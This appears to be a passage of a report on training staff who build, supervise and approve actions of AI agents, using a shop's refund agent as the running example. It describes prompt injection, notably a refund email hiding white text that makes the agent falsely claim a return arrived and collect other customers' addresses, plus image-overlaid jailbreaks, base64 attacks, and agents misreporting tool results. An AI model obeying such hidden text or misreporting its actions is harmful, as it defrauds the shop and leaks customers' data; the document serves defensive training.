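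A 1.7-point improvement does little against an attacker who needs only one click. Suppose the attacker emails 50 employees, each with an independent 10% chance of clicking. The probability that at least one clicks is 99.5%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, that probability is still 98.7%.

Employees also had to take an online security course every year. Those who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. This comparison had no untrained group, so it can't rule out a benefit that lasts for years. But earlier studies that Ho and colleagues cite found that gains on security tests disappear within one to five months, so a benefit that lasted for years would be surprising.

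Completing a course may predict little because it often shows only that someone clicked the last button. Employees left more than half of the training pages within ten seconds of failing a test, and they completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive session had 19% lower odds of later clicking a phishing link than those who received one but didn't finish it, perhaps because they were already more careful. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because employees who finished a static page did no better than those who didn't. However, finishing an interactive session takes more effort, so it may be a stronger sign of a careful person.

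A trial at a US financial technology firm found no significant benefit from training. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, compared 6,023 employees who had watched a lecture, 6,026 who had also done interactive exercises, and 462 who had received no training. With so few untrained employees, the margin of error is nearly three percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one found in San Diego. An earlier poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, had reported that interactive training raised reporting of phishing by 37% among about 4,000 employees at a US fintech firm, but the larger trial found no significant effect on reporting.

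Reminders may account for most of the benefit training has. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) tested 4,554 employees of one company with three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. A message warning of consequences for failing further tests worked as well as training material. Lain and colleagues conclude that people fall for phishing more from inattention than from ignorance. Rewards for reporting didn't help, and compulsory training didn't significantly improve the most susceptible employees' results.

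Feedback can also make people more likely to click. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. Employees who clicked in one test clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. The researchers attribute most repeat clicking to lasting differences between people, but they also estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The higher figure would account for most of the gap. Some people may take more risks after a mistake has no consequences.

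The page's design seemed to matter. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails, or that framed the lesson around emotions or mental shortcuts, could largely remove the effect. Pages that marked the warning signs in the email made the effect slightly worse. Everyone who clicked saw a page of some kind, so the study can't separate the effect of the training from that of the click.

### What carries over to generative AI

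Attention probably matters when approving an agent's actions, as it does when reading email, because people in both settings see mostly harmless items and have other work to do. The difficulty of the test also matters in both. At the financial technology firm, 7% of employees clicked on easy phishing emails and 15% on hard ones, so a company that tests its reviewers with only obviously dangerous commands will probably overestimate them.

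The effect of phishing training may not be the same size for people supervising AI agents. A victim has to see a phishing email for it to work, but a prompt injection can stay invisible to the supervisor, and training can't help someone see text that the screen omits. Ignoring a suspicious email also causes little disruption, whereas refusing a permission prompt stops work that the user wants done. A reviewer may answer hundreds of prompts in a session, while the San Diego employees received one test email a month.

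Other differences favour training for AI work. Checking an agent is part of a reviewer's job, while hospital staff tend to treat security as secondary. Programmers can also run suspicious code in a sandbox, which is a more reliable test than looking for spelling mistakes in an email.

### The Bifröst study

There seem to be few trials of training people to recognise prompt injection, supervise agents or review AI-written code. The closest studies examine what people do with insecure code from an AI assistant.

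Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Aware but Unprepared*, gave 61 students in an undergraduate security class two programming tasks, using a classroom system called Bifröst. All the students had used AI coding tools before, and 51 had completed security coursework. The researchers had secretly trained a small model to suggest insecure code, which students could request in their code editor. The tasks didn't mention security. Students could change or reject the suggestions, and two analysis programs then checked their submissions for the planted flaws.

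In the first task, students wrote a function to encrypt data. The model suggested ECB, an encryption mode that turns identical blocks of data into identical output and so reveals patterns. Of the 61 students, 58 submitted the insecure code. In the second task, they wrote a function to run Linux commands, and the model suggested a setting that can let an attacker add commands. Sixty students submitted code with that setting.

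Distrust of AI did little to prevent insecure submissions. Before the tasks, 31 students said they distrusted the security of AI-generated code, but 28 of them still submitted the insecure encryption. The other three were the only students who avoided it. Two asked the model for a secure mode by name, and the third replaced the model's suggested mode.

Park and colleagues conclude that the students had the knowledge but didn't apply it unprompted. The results show a lack of habit, but the researchers never asked the students to look for flaws, so some may have lacked the skill as well. The study also had no comparison group without security courses, so it can't show whether the coursework helped. The flaw in the second task is dangerous only if an outsider can influence the command, so some students may have thought it harmless in a class exercise.

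Each student then received a report explaining the flaws in their code. Among the 21 students whose survey answers the researchers could match, the number who distrusted the security of AI-generated code rose from 10 to 15. Park and colleagues didn't set another task to see whether the students' code improved. Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that more awareness doesn't necessarily lead to more care, since developers who knew of incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review.

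### What happens when someone asks for security

Another experiment separates skill from habit more clearly. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) paid 80 freelance developers to write code to register users and store their passwords, randomly assigning 20 to each of four sets of instructions. In the group with no special instructions, 15 developers stored passwords in plain text, where anyone who steals the database can read them.

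The researchers then asked those 15 to store the passwords securely. All 15 revised their code, and 12 scored at least 5 out of 7 for security. The whole group's median score rose from 0 to 6. Most of these developers could therefore store passwords securely, or find out how, once someone asked them to. In the group whose instructions asked for secure storage from the start, only three developers first stored the passwords in plain text.

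A survey alone would have overstated how many developers use secure storage without being asked. Of the 40 developers whose instructions asked for it, 31 said they would have used it anyway, but only four of the 20 without special instructions did.

These reminders were not training, and the researchers didn't test whether the developers remembered security on their next job. The reminders also worked less well for developers whose instructions required an AI tool but didn't mention security. Their median score rose from 0 to only 2.

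People may also ignore a warning when an AI assistant recommends something insecure. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, studied 76 freelance developers, some of whom used an assistant that suggested MD5, an outdated method for protecting passwords. Security prompts, warnings and written guidelines raised awareness, but 32% of the developers warned about insecure suggestions still accepted weak code, often confidently.

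### Training or safer defaults

Ho and colleagues argue that an organisation with a limited budget would probably get more protection from technical measures than from phishing training. For example, a password manager that fills in a password only on the correct website protects an employee who doesn't notice that a site is fake. The shop's cap on refunds similarly stops a large fraudulent payment whether or not Priya is paying attention.

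Defaults can also supply the reminder that developers in Yardim and colleagues' study needed. A company can automatically add a security instruction to every request, so developers don't have to remember it. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an experiment in which a short instruction of this kind at the start of the prompt reduced vulnerabilities in code from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by up to 56%.

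Someone still has to configure the defaults, handle exceptions and notice new attacks, and this is the usual defence of training. Configuration matters a great deal, since missing rules more than doubled the average harm in Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation. But this is a reason to train the few people who write the rules, and little evidence that a course for everyone is worthwhile. Exceptions such as the manager's promised refund need someone with the facts and the authority to decide, which a course can't provide.

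People are good at noticing new attacks, at least as a group. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) found that the usual form of phishing training was ineffective, but that employees' reports were a practical way to detect phishing. When Rozema and Davis broke their results down by email and training group, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked in 36% to 55% of cases. A few reports can be enough to detect an attack. The university employees in Hydari and colleagues' study reported 5.6% of test emails. At that rate, if people act independently, there is about a 94% chance that at least one of 50 targeted employees will report an attack, though the report may come after the first click.

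Training didn't significantly improve the timing of reports at the financial technology firm. The reply therefore shows that organisations need people, but not that a general course makes them more effective. The shop should probably pay for safer defaults first, make it easy to report anything odd, and reserve most of its training budget for employees who configure the agent or review its actions. These employees may still learn little of use if the shop keeps scoring them on how many requests they close. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets as well as providing training.

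### Features that the evidence favours

The best-supported measure is to ask people specifically for security at the time of the task. This made a large difference in Yardim and colleagues' randomised experiment, and reminders also helped in phishing tests. But the experiment covered only one coding task, and a reminder on every permission prompt would probably become as easy to ignore as the prompt itself.

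Moderate evidence supports practice with quick feedback. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught more silent defects after seeing their earlier results, though the study had no comparison group without feedback. The better results among San Diego employees who completed interactive training are also encouraging, though they may reflect a selection effect. Feedback may not have to be immediate, since Lain and colleagues found that training delivered a day later worked as well. Hydari and colleagues' results suggest that feedback should tell people what to do next time, such as where to report a suspicious message.

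Repeating the training could plausibly help, but this is less certain. Gains in quiz scores fade within months, and the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study seemed to lose their extra alertness after a single correct task. Yet San Diego employees who completed more training sessions didn't click on fewer phishing links. Lectures, static pages and compulsory completion have the weakest support.

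To find out whether its training works, an organisation needs unannounced tests and an untrained comparison group. If San Diego had sent everyone the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in June, clicks would have fallen by more than 90% without any training. The shop could train half its reviewers in spring and the rest in autumn, and add the same fake fraudulent requests to both groups' work over the summer.

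## What training for developers and operators should contain

A security course for all staff seems to change little, so the shop should focus its training on the few people who build, configure or supervise its agent. Official texts already require some training for them but don't specify most of its content.

### What the rules require in late 2026

The UK government wrote its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) partly as the basis for an international standard. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published that standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. The two documents have almost identical wording. Neither is a law, though a customer could make compliance a condition of a contract.

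Both documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so an organisation that claims to follow either one has to do everything under "shall". It has to include AI security in its security training, keep the material up to date and tailor it to people's roles. Developers have to be trained in secure coding and system design for AI. All staff have to keep up with the latest AI-related threats, the requirement with the least evidence behind it. The organisation could meet that requirement with an occasional bulletin, a method both documents suggest, and spend its money on training for particular roles. Neither document says how many hours the training should take, how often it should happen or how to find out whether it works.

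Building in ways for people to oversee an AI system is recommended but not required. But an organisation that counts human oversight among its safeguards must design, verify and maintain technical measures to ensure the oversight reduces risk. If the shop lists Priya's approval as a safeguard, it should check that her screen shows the right facts and that a refusal stops the payment.

From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's binding AI Act required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced this with a weaker duty. Companies must now take measures to help their staff develop AI literacy, but they needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty didn't suit every company and burdened smaller ones. The weaker duty still covers ordinary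 systems such as the refund agent. Member states must set penalties for any breach of the Act, though these can be as mild as a warning.

Stricter rules apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override the output, and stop the systems safely. *Article 26* requires companies that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The July amendment postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The refund agent probably belongs to neither group.

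Suppliers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between suppliers and the companies that use their systems in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Awareness alone may not make people more careful, since the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of security incidents were no more careful than the rest.

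Guidance from OWASP and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is advisory. ETSI lists NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the OWASP AI Exchange as references for its training principle, but an organisation can conform to the ETSI standard without using them.

| Provision | Source | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support the AI literacy of staff who work with AI systems | AI Act, Article 4 | Law |
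| Enable overseers to understand, override and stop a high-risk system | AI Act, Article 14 | Law from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Assign oversight of a high-risk system to trained people with authority | AI Act, Article 26 | Law from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Tailor AI security training to roles, and train developers in secure design | UK code and ETSI | Required of organisations that choose to follow them |
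| Verify the measures that make human oversight work, where it is a safeguard | UK code and ETSI | Required of organisations that choose to follow them |
| Encourage employees to report AI security risks | UK code and ETSI | Recommended |
| Use guidance from NIST and OWASP | References in ETSI | Optional |

### Starting from decisions

Employers' AI courses tend to concentrate on productivity, according to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, a proposal from the European think tank interface. A security course can also fail if it explains how language models work without changing what anyone does at work. To avoid this, the shop can list the decisions each person makes and teach only what could change one of them. Priya needs to know that the agent's summary may repeat a stranger's claim, but not how developers train a model.

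There is good evidence that people get many of these decisions wrong, but much less that training helps.

| Topic | Evidence of a problem | Support for training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for secure code | Most developers stored passwords in plain text when nobody mentioned security | Randomised experiment with reminders, on one task |
| Reviewing AI-written code | Programmers missed most silent defects | Better results after feedback, but no comparison group |
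| Reporting concerns | Few university employees reported fake phishing emails | Phishing trials with mixed results |
| Designing approval requests | People approved more harmful actions when the screen told them less | Expert advice, since the experiment tested screens and not training |
| Verifying an agent's claims | Hardly anyone identified an attack when the only protection was a static notice | Expert advice |
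| Threat modelling, least access and checks on model output | Successful attacks in experiments and red teaming | Expert advice |
| Handling secrets, reading logs, stopping a system and preserving evidence | Incidents and surveys | Expert advice |

Where the support is only expert advice, the shop should keep the lesson short and measure the result itself.

### A shared core

Everyone who works with the agent should understand why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data. A trainer can print everything the model receives for one refund request, including any hidden text, with the formatting removed. Staff then underline the sentences the agent should obey. They'll find this easy if labels show who wrote each sentence, and much harder if the trainer removes the labels.

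The same lesson should cover photographs. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepted both text and images. It usually refused to produce illegal content when they asked in text alone, but often complied when they overlaid the instructions on an image. A photograph of a cracked kettle could therefore contain instructions that the shop's agent would follow. Staff should learn to ask who could have written or altered anything the agent has read.

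Developers and operators also need to know what each safeguard misses. The trainer should show Priya real requests that each safeguard wrongly passed, with the shop's own miss rates if it has them. A diagram with six layers of protection may persuade her that someone else has already checked.

An attacker may be able to use prompt injection to make the agent send out anything it can read. Staff therefore shouldn't paste secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, into a conversation with the agent, and developers shouldn't put them in its standing instructions. The agent should have its own login, so the shop can cancel it without locking out anyone else, and that login should have narrow rights. Anyone who exposes a secret by mistake should cancel it before working out what happened. To practise, the shop can leave a fake access token in a test folder, "leak" it, and time how long staff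 take to cancel it.

The last common topic is how to report a concern. Everyone should know one address or phone number for reports and have used it at least once in a drill. A report needs only what the person saw, when, and which case it concerned. Asking for proof would discourage vague but useful reports that something looks odd. Whoever receives a report should tell the sender what came of it, because people who never hear back may stop reporting.

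### What developers should practise

**Threat modelling.** Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an attack by naming the system, the actor, the attacker's methods, the weakness that makes the attack possible and the impact. A trainee at the shop might describe the burglar like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Refund agent with access to email and order records |
| Actor | A burglar who poses as a customer |
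| Method | Ask about a delivery in a refund email |
| Weakness | The agent shares order details with any sender |
| Impact | The burglar learns where to find expensive parcels |

One fix for this weakness would be to send order details only to the address on the order. The actor may also be innocent. A customer might forward an old promotional email that tells readers to claim a full refund, and the agent might treat this as an instruction. Trainees should therefore write at least one entry with an innocent actor.

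They should also look beyond the examples in the standards. ETSI requires developers to analyse threats and suggests covering data poisoning (planting harmful material in training data) and two attacks that extract information about that data. Prompt injection, the shop's most urgent problem, is mentioned in the standard's introduction but not in this list of examples.

Both the UK code and the ETSI standard require organisations to grant an AI system only the permissions it needs. Developers can practise this by removing every permission from a test copy of the agent, running fifty ordinary refund requests, and restoring a permission only when a request fails without it. They should then check whether a narrower permission would do, such as reading one customer's order rather than searching everybody's. The agent's abilities should be limited in the same way, so an agent that never needs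 photographs shouldn't accept them.

Developers already learn not to trust what a stranger types into a web form, and they should treat a model's output the same way. If an agent tries to issue a $340 refund, ordinary code should look up the price paid instead of accepting the figure. If the agent writes a reply to a customer, code can remove links to other websites. These checks are useful even when nobody is attacking. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents called real tools with the wrong values or misreported what a tool had returned. In one study they cite, work to improve models' reasoning made such errors more common.

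**AI-written code.** Before reading the agent's code, reviewers should write down what the code has to do and choose some inputs that could break it. They should be especially careful with an unfamiliar programming language, because Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers also rely on AI too much when they work slightly outside their expertise.

Dependencies are packages of other people's code that a program uses. An agent can recommend a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can then publish malicious code under that name. The reviewer should check that each new package is real and comes from the expected publisher, and that the program needs it. In the exercise, a trainer adds a lookalike package to a proposed change that otherwise works and sees who asks about it.

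**Testing safeguards.** Trainees should test the refund function as if an attacker already controlled the model, by sending harmful calls directly to the function. This shows what the fixed rules stop on their own. Trainees should also send harmless requests to count false alarms.

The first hour of training should cover simple attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 web pages that appeared to have evaded a phishing detector. The attackers had mostly used easy tricks, such as cropping images and stretching logos. The standard also recommends independent testers, since developers tend to test for the attacks they had in mind when they wrote the code.

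A developer should show a draft permission prompt to a colleague who has seen nothing else, and ask what approving it would do and how to check the agent's claim. If the colleague can't answer, the developer should redesign the prompt before adding any training on how to read it.

### What operators should practise

A log of an agent's work usually contains the request, the material the agent read, its tool calls and their results, and its own explanations. Operators should read the tool calls first. The explanations may be mistaken, or an attacker may have influenced them, and they are easier to assess once the operator knows what the agent did.

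An operator can recognise drift by asking which part of the task each action serves. The investigation should start with the first action that has no plausible purpose in the task. In OpenAI's ExploitGym test, the network scan had such a purpose, but the agents' message board didn't. A trainee needs to read plenty of normal logs before strange ones stand out, so the first exercise should contain mostly ordinary runs.

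Verifying a claim independently means using a source that neither the agent nor the sender controls. To check the late refund, Priya should call the manager on the number in the staff directory, because a number in the email may be the fraudster's. She should also ask an open question, such as "What did you agree with this customer?" If she reads out the agent's version and asks whether it is right, a busy manager may just say yes.

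Refusing under pressure depends partly on skill and partly on how the shop treats people. In a role-play, a colleague can play a furious customer or a manager who wants the queue cleared by noon. The trainee practises saying briefly what is missing, for example, "I can pay this as soon as the warehouse confirms the return." The manager should also take part, because one public complaint about a slow refund could undo the lesson.

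Operators should stop the agent themselves in a test system to find out what keeps running afterwards. Pausing a refund agent, for example, may not cancel refunds that are already waiting at the bank, and an agent stopped halfway through a job may have told a customer about a payment it never made. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to stop in a safe state, which is a sensible aim for a refund agent too.

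After a stop, the operator should save the original email with its attachments, the log, the agent's instructions and the model version. Restarting or updating the agent first could destroy some of these. The saved email is still dangerous, so nobody should ask another AI assistant to summarise it if that assistant has access to anything valuable. The shop should keep logs where the agent can't edit them. Companies that use high-risk systems will have to keep their logs for at least six months under Article 26, and the shop could adopt the same minimum. The operator then escalates the case under the shop's procedure.

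The table turns these topics into exercises for the people around the refund agent.

| Role | Decision | Knowledge | Exercise | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which permissions should the agent have? | What each tool could damage, and what ordinary code can enforce | Rebuild the agent's permissions from nothing | Harmful calls that still work when a tester controls the model's output |
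| Support employee who approves | Approve, refuse or check? | The shop's customs, and which facts on the screen come from the agent | Fake requests in the normal queue | Frauds stopped, and honest customers refused |
| Operator on duty | Let the agent continue or pause it? | What a normal log looks like | Recorded runs, a few of which leave the task | Minutes from the first stray action to the pause |
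| Abuse reviewer | Suspend these accounts? | Innocent explanations for suspicious patterns | Old cases with the outcomes removed | Correct decisions in both directions |
| Incident responder | What to save, and what else to check? | Where the records are, and which ones the agent can change | Reconstruct an attack from saved records | Share of the agent's actions identified |
| Manager | Keep the agent off while sales suffer? | What the agent can do, and which earlier alerts staff dismissed | A drill in which a colleague demands an early restart | No restart before someone has tested the fix |

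### An exercise with the refund agent

This exercise tests several roles with one malicious email. The shop runs it on a copy of its system with invented customers and a payment function that moves no money. Staff know that such tests take place, but not when.

In the email, a customer says that their $340 espresso machine leaks, that they have posted it back and that they would like a refund. The email also contains white text on a white background, with instructions for the agent to record that the warehouse has received the machine and to attach a list of everyone else who recently bought one, with their addresses.

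The exercise shouldn't depend on whether the model obeys. A good model might ignore the hidden text, and staff would then have nothing to catch. The trainer therefore replays a scripted run in which the agent does what the attacker wants. The operator on duty sees this log:

| Time | Agent's action | What the operator should notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Opens the customer's email | Normal |
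| 10:02:14 | Looks up the customer's order | Normal |
| 10:02:19 | Searches for all recent orders of espresso machines | The refund doesn't require this |
| 10:02:23 | Opens 30 other customers' records | The agent is collecting addresses |
| 10:02:31 | Requests approval for a $340 refund because "the return has arrived" | The agent never consulted the warehouse records |
| 10:02:34 | Drafts a reply with an attachment | The attachment may contain the addresses |

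The fifth line is the hardest to read correctly because the evidence is a missing step. The agent states that the machine has arrived, but no earlier action could have provided that information. A trainee who reads only the explanations will probably accept the claim.

Priya sees the permission prompt but not the log. The prompt shows the amount, the original card and the agent's reason. A separate line, which ordinary software copies from the warehouse database, reads "No return recorded." The records are sometimes a day behind, so this alone doesn't prove fraud. Priya should put the refund on hold and call the warehouse. A colleague there who knows about the exercise tells her that nothing has arrived. Ten minutes later, another colleague phones, posing as the customer, and threatens to post a bad review. Priya should still refuse the refund and report the case.

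| Role | Right response | Target time |
|---|---|---|
| Support employee | Hold the refund, call the warehouse, then refuse and report | 10 minutes from opening the prompt |
| Operator on duty | Pause the agent and hold its outgoing emails | 5 minutes from the first stray search |
| Incident responder | Save the evidence, search for similar emails and find out whether any addresses left the shop | 1 hour from the report |
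| Developer | Reproduce the attack, limit the agent to the sender's own orders and rerun the ordinary test requests | 1 working day |
| Manager | Keep the agent off until the developer has tested the fix, and have staff process refunds by hand | Until the restart |

The target times are starting points that the shop should adjust after the first round. It should also test each role separately before running the whole exercise. If the operator pauses the agent while Priya is still checking the refund, her test ends early and the shop learns little about how she performs.

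One email can't measure anyone's catch rate. Suppose that over several months the shop gives Priya and Tom five malicious requests each, along with 40 honest ones adapted from old cases. The results here are invented.

| | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests stopped within 10 minutes | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Honest requests refused | 1 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Average time per request | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |

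Priya looks like the better guard once the shop applies these rates to its real work. Out of 1,000 requests, about two would be malicious. Tom would stop both, while Priya would miss 0.8 on average and lose the shop about $270. But Tom would turn away about 125 more honest customers than Priya and spend 50 more hours on the work. If losing an honest customer costs the shop $50, his extra refusals would cost over $6,000.

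Tom may simply need to learn to check a doubtful request instead of refusing it, so a short hold that ends in payment shouldn't count as a false alarm, though the time it takes should count. The shop should record a missed attack as a failure to meet the target time. If it averaged only the times for catches, someone who caught one easy attack quickly would seem faster than someone who caught all five.

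Priya and Tom each had only five malicious requests, so the gap between them could easily be luck. The shop should use the combined results of its staff to judge the training, and wait for several more rounds before judging any one person.

Feedback should come on the same day as the exercise. The trainer shows each person the clue they could have used and the step to take next time, and asks those who caught the attack what gave it away. If several people missed the same clue, the problem is probably the screen. The exercise also needs a code word that means "this is real", because a real attack may arrive while everyone assumes the trainer sent it.

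### How often to train, and when to start again

Before the July 2026 amendment, the National Law Review reported European Commission advice that AI literacy programmes will need frequent and specific training. Research on phishing shows that the gains from training fade within months, which gives a rough idea of how often to repeat it. The shop could reasonably start with a few fake requests every month, a drill for stopping the agent every three months and the full exercise twice a year, though no trial supports this schedule. If results fall noticeably between rounds, the shop should train more often, and if they stay level, it can train less often.

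Retraining staff when the system changes is better than retraining them on a fixed schedule. ETSI requires organisations to review threats whenever they add or change a setting, and recommends that developers test a major update as if it were a new model. It doesn't explicitly require retraining for the people who supervise the system, but these changes can also make their knowledge out of date.

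A better model may be open to attacks that its predecessor couldn't read. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models often understand instructions in base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits, while a smaller model may not. An operator who has learned to ignore such strings could therefore miss an attack on a larger model. Larger models in one family also followed users' instructions more closely, which may make them easier to manipulate.

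A new model may take different steps to do the same job, so operators can judge less reliably whether a log looks normal. Before they supervise it alone, they should read perhaps twenty ordinary runs and repeat an old exercise. A new tool requires a new threat model and a drill on the worst thing the tool can do. If the organisation only rearranges the approval screen, a five-minute demonstration may be enough, as long as someone checks that people can still find the amount and the destination.

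### Keeping manual skill alive

Some of the training should be done without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations preserve people's knowledge of the work, to counter the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. They are especially concerned about beginners, who may never develop the skill if an AI system does the work from the start. A new support employee should therefore process refunds by hand for a few weeks before approving the agent's proposals. This is expert advice, and it would be fairly easy to test by having half the new employees start by hand and half start with the agent, then comparing what share of the agent's mistakes each group catches.

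Experienced staff need practice too. If the shop receives 10,000 refund requests a month, it could have people handle a random 2% of them from the first email to the payment. At six minutes each, these 200 requests would take the team 20 hours a month. For some of the other requests, Priya could write down her own decision before seeing the agent's proposal. This would give her practice and show the shop where she and the agent disagree.

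Developers can practise by occasionally fixing a fault or reviewing a change without an AI assistant. They should choose parts of the system that they would have to repair quickly in an emergency, such as the code that limits refunds.

Manual practice is easier to justify because the shop also needs staff who can process refunds when an operator pauses the agent. A team that processes 200 requests by hand every month can take over for an afternoon, and an operator who knows this will probably find it easier to pause the agent.
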